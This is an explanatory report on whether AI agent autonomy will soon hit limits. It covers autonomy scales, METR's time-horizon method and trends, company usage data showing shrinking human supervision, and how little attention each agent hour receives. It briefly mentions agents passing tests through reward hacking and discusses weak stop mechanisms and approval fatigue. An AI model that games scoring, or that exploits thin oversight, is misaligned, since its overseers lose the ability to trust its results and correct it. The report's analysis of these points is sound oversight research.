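# Whether AI autonomy will soon reach its limits

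## What autonomy, oversight and a limit mean

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, operating a web browser or sending messages. A chatbot without tools can only answer. Most of the agents in wide use first appeared, or gained their main abilities to act, in 2024 and 2025. Since then, agents have become able to finish longer pieces of work without help, and the people who use them have begun to check fewer of the steps. Some observers expect this to go on for years. Others expect it to stop fairly soon because electricity or chips will run short, the systems will fail on long tasks, checking their work will cost too much, or laws will restrict them. The two camps often mean different things by "autonomy" and "limit", so it helps to define the terms before weighing any evidence.

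### How an agent works

There is no agreed definition of an agent. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and set four conditions for inclusion rather than choose among existing definitions. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, change something outside the conversation, and cope with loosely worded instructions. For the second condition, they looked for at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent more simply in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This report uses Anthropic's definition from here on.

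An AI agent runs as a loop. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, receives the user's request and a list of available tools. Its output can include a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a command to run the tests in a certain folder. Ordinary software around the model (engineers call it a harness or scaffold) reads that line, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model has received. The model then produces its next output from this longer text. The loop repeats until the output contains a final answer or a question instead of a tool call, or until a person stops it or it reaches a preset budget.

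This loop can run without a human. A person takes part only where someone has added a step for one, usually by making the harness hold a tool call until the user approves it. Removing that step can be as easy as changing a setting.

### Three quantities inside one trend

The phrase "growing autonomy" conflates three quantities. *Capable autonomy* is how much work an agent could finish without human help. Researchers usually express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a stated chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Granted autonomy* is how much an agent is allowed to do in practice without human help. *Oversight* means people, or systems acting for them, watching, approving, correcting or stopping what an agent does. It can be measured in minutes of human attention per hour of agent work.

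Suppose a company uses an agent to repair bugs in its billing software. The agent can finish repairs that would take a skilled programmer one hour, the harness holds every file edit for approval, and an engineer spends twenty minutes reading and clicking for each hour that the agent runs. From this starting point, any one of the three quantities can move alone:

- The company installs a better model that could finish four-hour repairs, but leaves the settings as they were and sends it the same small bugs. Capable autonomy has risen.
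- The engineer turns on automatic approval and spends the same twenty minutes watching the log, ready to press stop. Granted autonomy has risen.
- The engineer keeps every approval but runs four agents side by side, giving each request a glance. Twenty minutes now cover four agent hours, or five minutes per hour. Oversight has fallen by three quarters.

Real products that run on the same company's models can also differ in autonomy. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build agents for routine office work, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent both run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase, while a Breeze agent can start automatically when a database entry changes and run in the background without any approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for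 AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

The thesis holds for any single product at a given moment. It is less convincing over several years, because few people will keep leaving an agent alone if it keeps failing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, makes the same distinction between autonomy and capability, but also describes an older scale by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy increases as capability improves. Both are probably right on their own timescale. Capability roughly limits how much autonomy it is sensible to grant, but the autonomy people actually grant can stay well below that limit for a long time. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang" and reports that its own models could handle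 more autonomy than they exercise. So even if the autonomy that models can handle stopped growing, the autonomy they are granted could still increase.

Oversight per hour can be measured against the agent's running time or against the time a human would need for the same work. If an agent takes twenty minutes to complete a task that would take a human four hours, and a person then spends five minutes checking the result, that is fifteen minutes of oversight per hour of running time but only 1.25 minutes per hour of human-equivalent work. Faster models raise the first figure but do not change the second, so a comparison across years must use the same measure throughout.

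### Scales of autonomy

Engineers began to grade autonomy long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles with mechanical arms and set out a ten-level scale for how much of the job to hand to a computer. At level 1 the human decides what to do and the computer only carries it out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects one, but the human still decides whether to act. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it announces its choice in time for the human to stop it, and at level 7 it does the job and reports afterwards. At level 8 it reports only if the human asks, and at level 9 only if its program selects the action for reporting. At level 10 the computer also determines whether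 to do the job at all.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts how later work split this single scale into separate types of automation, and how the car industry built its own version, the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, the most useful successor is the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. They illustrate it with the same agent, tools and request at every level, and vary only the design. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

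| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request | Full control of the workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and divide the tasks | The user can edit or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | The user can pause it and request changes, but cannot take over |
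| 4. Approver | The agent picks sources, data and format, and stops only when blocked or before a consequential action | The user supplies logins and accepts or rejects |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, working around every obstacle | The user can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

When Staufer and colleagues applied this scale to products on sale at the end of 2025, chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while a person designed an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5. A single product can also span several levels, depending on which feature the user picks, so it makes little sense to assign one level to AI as a whole.

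The scale has two weaknesses as a measure. First, it leaves out the stakes, as its designers recognise when they separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions. A program that can only use a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. Second, the proposed test finds the least help an agent needs, which is close to capable autonomy, rather than how much autonomy people grant it. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set score, and assigns the level at which it passed. Measuring the autonomy people grant requires looking at products and how people use them.

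### Forms of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor it and intervene when needed. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the role and trained the person who fills it. A programmer using a coding agent usually hasn't been assigned or trained to oversee it, and has their own work to finish.

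Three forms of oversight matter most for agents, and they correspond to levels 5, 6 and 7 of the 1978 scale. In *approval*, the agent proposes a step and waits for consent. This can prevent an irreversible mistake, but a person has to be present, and the agent can go no faster than that person responds. In *watching with the power to interrupt*, the agent carries on unless someone stops it, which requires a stop mechanism that works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, says operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must have no way to tamper with the mechanism. Only 20 of the 30 products in the Agent Index had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. In *review afterwards*, a person reads the log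 or inspects the finished work. This takes less effort because the reviewer can pick a convenient time and check only a sample, but any damage has already happened by then.

Not everyone agrees that approval belongs on this list. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by its place in the chain of causes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains that in their taxonomy, a person *in the loop* is someone without whom the process produces no output, while a person *on the loop* stands outside a process that would run anyway and can correct it. They count only the second as oversight. The distinction matters because someone whose click the software needs in order to continue is part of the system, and may click from habit. Most other work, including the Singapore Consensus, still counts approval checkpoints as oversight. This wider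 definition is more practical for measuring a trend, since software can log both approvals and interruptions, but a large number of approvals is then weak evidence of safety.

The same taxonomy includes anticipatory oversight, in which people decide in advance what an agent may do. An administrator might allow an agent to edit files in one folder but block it from sending email. This decision takes a few minutes and applies to all later work, so it adds little to a count of human minutes per hour of work. Automated monitoring can also make that count understate oversight. If a second AI model screens each action and passes only the doubtful ones to a person, human minutes fall but some oversight remains. How much remains depends on how good the second model is.

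One form of oversight cannot simply replace another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a small error in the inputs to a tool. For example, deleting the old backups may be a sound plan, but the command that carries it out may name the wrong folder.

The number of minutes also doesn't measure how well people use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, because agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and users who face a stream of requests stop reading what they approve (approval fatigue). If the minutes that disappear were spent on such approvals, little oversight is lost. The Singapore Consensus accepts that approving every action becomes impossible as chains of actions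 grow longer, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve fewer steps by hand but interrupt more often, which suggests that part of the change is a move from one form of oversight to another. A fall in approvals alone therefore doesn't show that oversight is vanishing.

### Three kinds of limit, and what "soon" means

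A *hard limit* is set by physics or mathematics, and no amount of money can move it. Light needs about a microsecond to cross 300 metres, so two chips that far apart can never exchange a result faster than that. A *cost limit* is the point at which further progress is possible but costs more than it is worth. If an agent's work saves a company $60 and checking it costs $80, the company will not use the agent for that job, however capable it is. An *imposed limit* is a restriction set by lawmakers, insurers, companies or users, who could also lift it. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk AI system or halt it with a stop button. This rule sets a minimum level of oversight but does not reduce capable autonomy.

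The kinds of limit differ most in what happens once the trend reaches them. A hard limit stays where it is. A cost limit moves with prices, and a cheaper chip or a better way of checking can remove it. A vote, a new insurance contract or a changed setting can remove an imposed limit, and an accident can create one just as quickly. If today's training methods stop producing better agents, that counts as a cost limit even though it looks like a hard one, because more research might get past it. It would count as a hard limit only if someone showed that no method could do better.

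"Soon" means before the end of 2031, a little over five years from December 2026. Growth can slow in that period without reaching a limit. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 1,024-fold in five years (ten doublings). If the doubling time stretches to a year, it still grows 32-fold. Oversight per hour cannot fall below zero, so if it levels off close to zero, the decline has ended because there is little oversight left to remove, not because an obstacle stopped it.

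A precise prediction therefore states which quantity will stop rising or falling, in which kind of work, by when, and why. "AI autonomy will hit a wall" states none of these. "Before the end of 2031, a shortage of electricity will stop capable autonomy from growing in software work" states all four, and so does "hospitals will still require a doctor's approval for every prescription an agent drafts at the end of 2031, because the law demands it". Both predictions could be true. Specifying the kind of work is particularly important because software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and software is unusually easy to test. Checking an agent's result in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort, so a trend observed among programmers may not hold in those fields.

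Judging such claims starts with measuring how long a task agents can finish alone and how much supervision people have already removed. One can then project the trend to 2031, check the projection against what has happened so far, and examine the proposed limits. Electricity, chips, training data and the speed of computation might hold back capable autonomy, and so might a tendency to fail on work that is long or hard to score. Granted autonomy depends on whether an unsupervised agent earns more than its mistakes cost, how much work people can review, and what organisations, insurers and legislators will allow. The outcome affects how urgently to fund research into better oversight.

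## Measuring how long a task agents can finish alone

Capable autonomy is the easiest of the three quantities to measure, because a researcher can give an agent a task, leave it alone and see whether it succeeds. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method, which converts an agent's successes and failures into a time horizon in minutes or hours of human work. METR has since revised the set of tasks twice.

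### From test runs to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks of very different lengths, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from example files, takes 56 minutes. Using a graphics chip to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours, and a few tasks take longer. A program scores the result of each task.

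METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than the ordinary mean would. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. When METR has no usable times for a task, it relies mainly on experts' estimates.

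The agent then attempts every task several times without help. The original study used about eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for the ongoing series, reports six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Staff check that the agent had enough computing budget to finish, and look for runs where the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring (reward hacking).

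Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. To summarise that decline in one number, METR fits a logistic curve, which runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The fit finds the *h* and β that best match the runs. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. For working by hand, it is easier to write the same curve in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

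*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so (137 / 25)^β = 4 and β is about 0.81. The curve then predicts the success rate for a task of any length. On a one-hour task, the odds are (137 / 60)^0.81, or about 2, so GPT-5 should succeed about 66% of the time. On an eight-hour task, it should succeed about 26% of the time.

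The same arithmetic gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons for any model, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. But a 50% chance of success is far too low for most work that people want to leave to an unsupervised agent. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but had grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days, compared with every 207 days for 50% horizons.

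The choice of curve is a matter of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a curve on which the success rate decays exponentially with the time a human takes. Both approaches ranked the models similarly and gave time horizons of the same order of magnitude. We therefore can't tell from a good fit why agents fail on longer tasks, or whether they must.

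### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later versions of the analysis produced shorter doubling times.

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time (95% confidence interval) | Leading model's 50% horizon |
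|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2025, later extended to o3 | 170 | 207 days for 2019–2025 (166–240) | o3: about 110 minutes |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 131 days from 2023 on (107–161) | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | About 3.6 months | GPT-6 Astra: about a work week |

The first two rows cover different periods, so their doubling times of 207 and 131 days are not directly comparable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the old and new tasks over the same periods. For models from 2023 on, the doubling time was 165 days (129–211) on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. For the whole period since 2019, it was about 196 days on both. Growth was therefore faster in the later years on both sets of tasks. The new tasks also made the recent part of the line steeper,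 lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

The two versions share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), so they are not independent tests. Even with this overlap, the doubling time changed by 34 days between versions, which shows how much it depends on which tasks go into the suite.

In spring 2026 the suite began to run out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had guessed that the leading model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that guess was much too low. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above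 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold rise in a year. This doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the version 1.1 figures for models since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days), so it is good evidence that the growth has continued but weak evidence that it has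 sped up.

The slope of this series is more reliable than any single measurement. Tasks of equal length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon but barely changes the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined another source of error: METR treats the human times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

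If every horizon were 2.3 times too long, agents would reach any given task length about five months later than the chart implies, because 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings and each doubling takes 131 days. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would distort the doubling time itself. METR may have introduced such a bias by, for example, giving the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

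### What a time horizon does not measure

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a human, not how long the agent works alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go, while a person would build it up through trial and error.

An AI with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours can also have much better odds on some 40-hour tasks than on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of AI-task pairs, all the runs had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Rerunning a failed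 agent therefore helps less than it would if runs were independent. Three independent tries with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, the figure is about 62%, even if each try at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success.

METR also compares agents with contractors who are new to the project, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. If those ratios held for longer tasks, work that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an experienced maintainer about two to eight hours.

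Agents are even further from doing whole jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In METR's own November tests, models were also weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people or agents could work on them in parallel.

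In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that others had extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may be extrapolation error, since METR had not measured those horizons directly. Staff familiarity with the work could account for much of the rest if the companies judged a task's length by how long their own staff would need. Even so, an employer who used METR's chart to judge what an agent can take over from experienced staff would expect far too much.

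In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's tests of video understanding, where the time a task took humans poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

### Why a tenfold rise can be easy or hard

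METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two rises are equally hard to achieve. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, from which questions each student got right. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a curve that could bend to fit the data.

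The curve came out nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. This means that, for AI systems, a typical 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder than a 2-minute one, and a model that can do the second can usually do the first. A small gain in ability therefore raises a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. To check that the bend was not an accident of the fit, the researchers used the curve to predict results on groups of tasks they had held back. Its predictions beat those of a straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy, though the margin for most individual AIs was too small to be certain.

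The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 period. It may also partly explain why version 1.1 moved the two GPT-4 estimates so far, since on a flat stretch a small change in the tasks changes the estimate a lot. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates without converting them to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

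Gregory Lewis makes a broader objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so they cannot settle whether AI is accelerating or reaching its limits. This is a strong argument against reading METR's chart as a measure of intelligence. It is weaker against using the chart to measure how long a task an agent can finish, because the quantity of interest is then human time, which has a natural unit.

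Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty to continue beyond about 30 hours, where version 1.1 ends. If difficulty levels off again there, horizons will jump with little gain in ability. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while ability keeps growing at its old pace. Such a stall would, while it lasted, be a limit for anyone who wants month-long projects done, but it would not mean that training had stopped producing better models.

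### Telling a plateau from a test that has run out of hard tasks

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a test can distinguish between models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle, because a good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%. When scores are near the top, progress appears to stop even if models are still improving, which researchers call saturation.

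The first sign of saturation on a time-horizon test is very uncertain estimates. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are five 30-hour tasks, and an agent solves three of them. With the steepness worked out above for GPT-5, the curve would cross 50% at about 49 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite. If the agent solved four, the crossing would move to about 164 hours. The real fit uses every task and is steadier, but the same weakness explains the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

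In a real plateau, successive models would keep failing at task lengths well represented in the suite, and their confidence intervals would stay fairly narrow. Opus 4.6 did not fit that pattern. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

Adding harder tasks settles more directly whether a plateau is real. If the newest models still get stuck at the same task length, the plateau is real. If their results differ again, the old test was too easy, as happened in 2026. METR's chart gained no new points for six months after the Mythos reading in May, and an observer could have mistaken the gap for the start of a plateau. Once METR had longer tasks, it measured the leading models at about a work week.

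Researchers can also check for progress without new tasks by requiring a higher success rate. Opus 4.6 reliably solved only four of those 19 long tasks, which left plenty of room for a better model to improve on its result. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, which is within the range of the old suite. Growth in the 80% horizon can therefore remain measurable after the 50% estimate has become unusable. If both stalled, it would be much harder to attribute the stall to the test.

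Faulty tasks can also make progress appear to level off. When METR moved to version 1.1, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and revised another 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. No agent can pass a task with a broken scorer without cheating, so a score that stays at 95% may already be the highest possible. Too small a computing budget has a similar effect. Someone has to read the failed runs to find out whether the agent, the task or the budget caused the failures.

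These problems will get worse if the trend continues, because longer tasks are more expensive to build and to time. METR has typically used about four human attempts per task. At that rate, thirty tasks of 40 hours each would take up to 4,800 hours of skilled work, nearly twice the total for the original study. If the length of task that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a suite that is hard enough for today's best models would need tasks ten times as long within a year. METR will probably have to estimate more of the human times instead of measuring them, and gaps like the one in the summer of 2026 are likely to recur.

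## Measuring how much supervision people remove

Granted autonomy depends on which settings people choose for an agent, how long they leave it alone and when they step in, so no laboratory test can measure it. The evidence comes from usage logs, and the companies that sell agents hold most of them. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts in 2026. Both companies profit when customers trust agents with more work, and they used AI models to classify much of the data.

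### Anthropic's study of everyday use

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers' own software use Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link calls into sessions. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers could follow whole sessions there, but only for one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

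Anthropic timed *turns* in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it.

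The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the mix of users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Turn length is also a rough measure. A faster model, or an agent that splits a job among several subagents, finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and a long turn doesn't show whether the user was watching.

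Users' settings provide more direct evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

The figures compare users who may have differed from the start, so they don't establish that people learn to trust the agent. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to let an agent work with less supervision. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the rise may be due to people finding the setting they wanted.

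Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's classification. These changes are consistent with the agent needing less help. But interventions per session would also fall if sessions became shorter, and the study gives no rate per hour.

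In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and Claude judged only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. When staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes counted people who weren't steering the agent, such as the writer of a message the agent was moderating. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the logs. Anthropic cannot see any review that some customers may do later in their own software.

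People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and because complex tasks probably come more often from experienced users. Mistakes are likely to be hardest to spot on the most complex tasks, where people were involved least often.

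### OpenAI's accounts of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company's research organisation uses coding agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and whether a person had intervened. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

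A second account with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, reports how often agents succeeded without intervention. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

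These figures are easy to confuse with the one from September. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and 60 succeed, 33 of them after a person has corrected the agent. Then 55% of the successes (33 of 60) needed intervention, and the unaided success rate is 27% (the other 27 successes out of 100 tasks). OpenAI also changed its method between the two accounts, so the November figures do not show how much the September figure has changed.

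### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. This could raise the success rate even if the agents stayed exactly the same. Between 1 August and 18 October, EconoTimes reported, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work:

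- If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 0.10 × 79% + 0.90 × 25%, or 30.4%.
- If monitoring grows to 40% of the tasks, the rate becomes 0.40 × 79% + 0.60 × 25%, or 46.6%.

That is a rise of about 16 percentage points even though the agents did not improve. The example is plausible, because OpenAI found that monitoring training runs was among the uses that grew notably between January and August. Sorting tasks by length does not remove the problem, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

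The distortion can also run the other way, because OpenAI's researchers increasingly delegated higher-level work, and people who trust an agent with harder problems will see more failures. METR's tests avoid both effects because every model faces the same tasks, and they show rapid improvement over the same period. Better agents therefore probably explain a good part of the rise from 23% to 46%, but we can't tell how much from the percentages alone. OpenAI could find out by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

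The problem matters less for granted autonomy than for capable autonomy. If researchers have learned which jobs they can safely leave unsupervised, granted autonomy rises because more work gets done without a person, even if the agents are no more capable.

### The arithmetic of attention

The number of hours agents run limits how closely people can watch them. If agents run for *r* hours per human working hour, and a person spends a share *s* of the day on oversight, each agent hour gets 60 × *s* / *r* minutes of attention. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1, a researcher who spent the whole day watching agents could give each agent hour about 19 minutes, and one who spent a quarter of the day could give it about 5.

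The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reported that agents' average daily running time had risen elevenfold by November, to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. The heaviest users had already passed that level in June, when staff at the 99th percentile of daily users regularly ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for more than 60 agent hours a day, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

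| Group at OpenAI | Agent hours per human working hour | Minutes per agent hour, watching all day | Minutes per agent hour, watching a quarter of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research organisation, mid-August | 3.1 | 19 | 5 |
| Average researcher, November account | 5.7 | 11 | 3 |
| 99th percentile of Codex users, June | 7.5 or more | 8 or less | 2 or less |

The table assumes an eight-hour working day and shows the most attention people could have given, which may be more than they gave. They also wouldn't divide it evenly. A researcher might study one important result for half an hour and ignore a routine job that ran all afternoon. Some of the running time must also fall when nobody is there to interrupt. At 5.7 workdays, or nearly 46 hours, of running time a day, each researcher has an average of almost two agents running around the clock.

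Supervision time is even lower when measured against the work done. If an agent works three times as fast as a person, five minutes of supervision per agent hour is less than two minutes for each hour the work would have taken a person.

The elevenfold increase in agent hours is harder to explain away than any single ratio. To keep the same number of minutes of checking per agent hour, someone who used to spend one hour a day on checking would now have to spend eleven. People can learn to check more efficiently, but the time they have for it each day is limited.

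### How far permission lags behind ability

Anthropic based its claim of a deployment overhang on a comparison of Claude Code's longest turns with METR's test results. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

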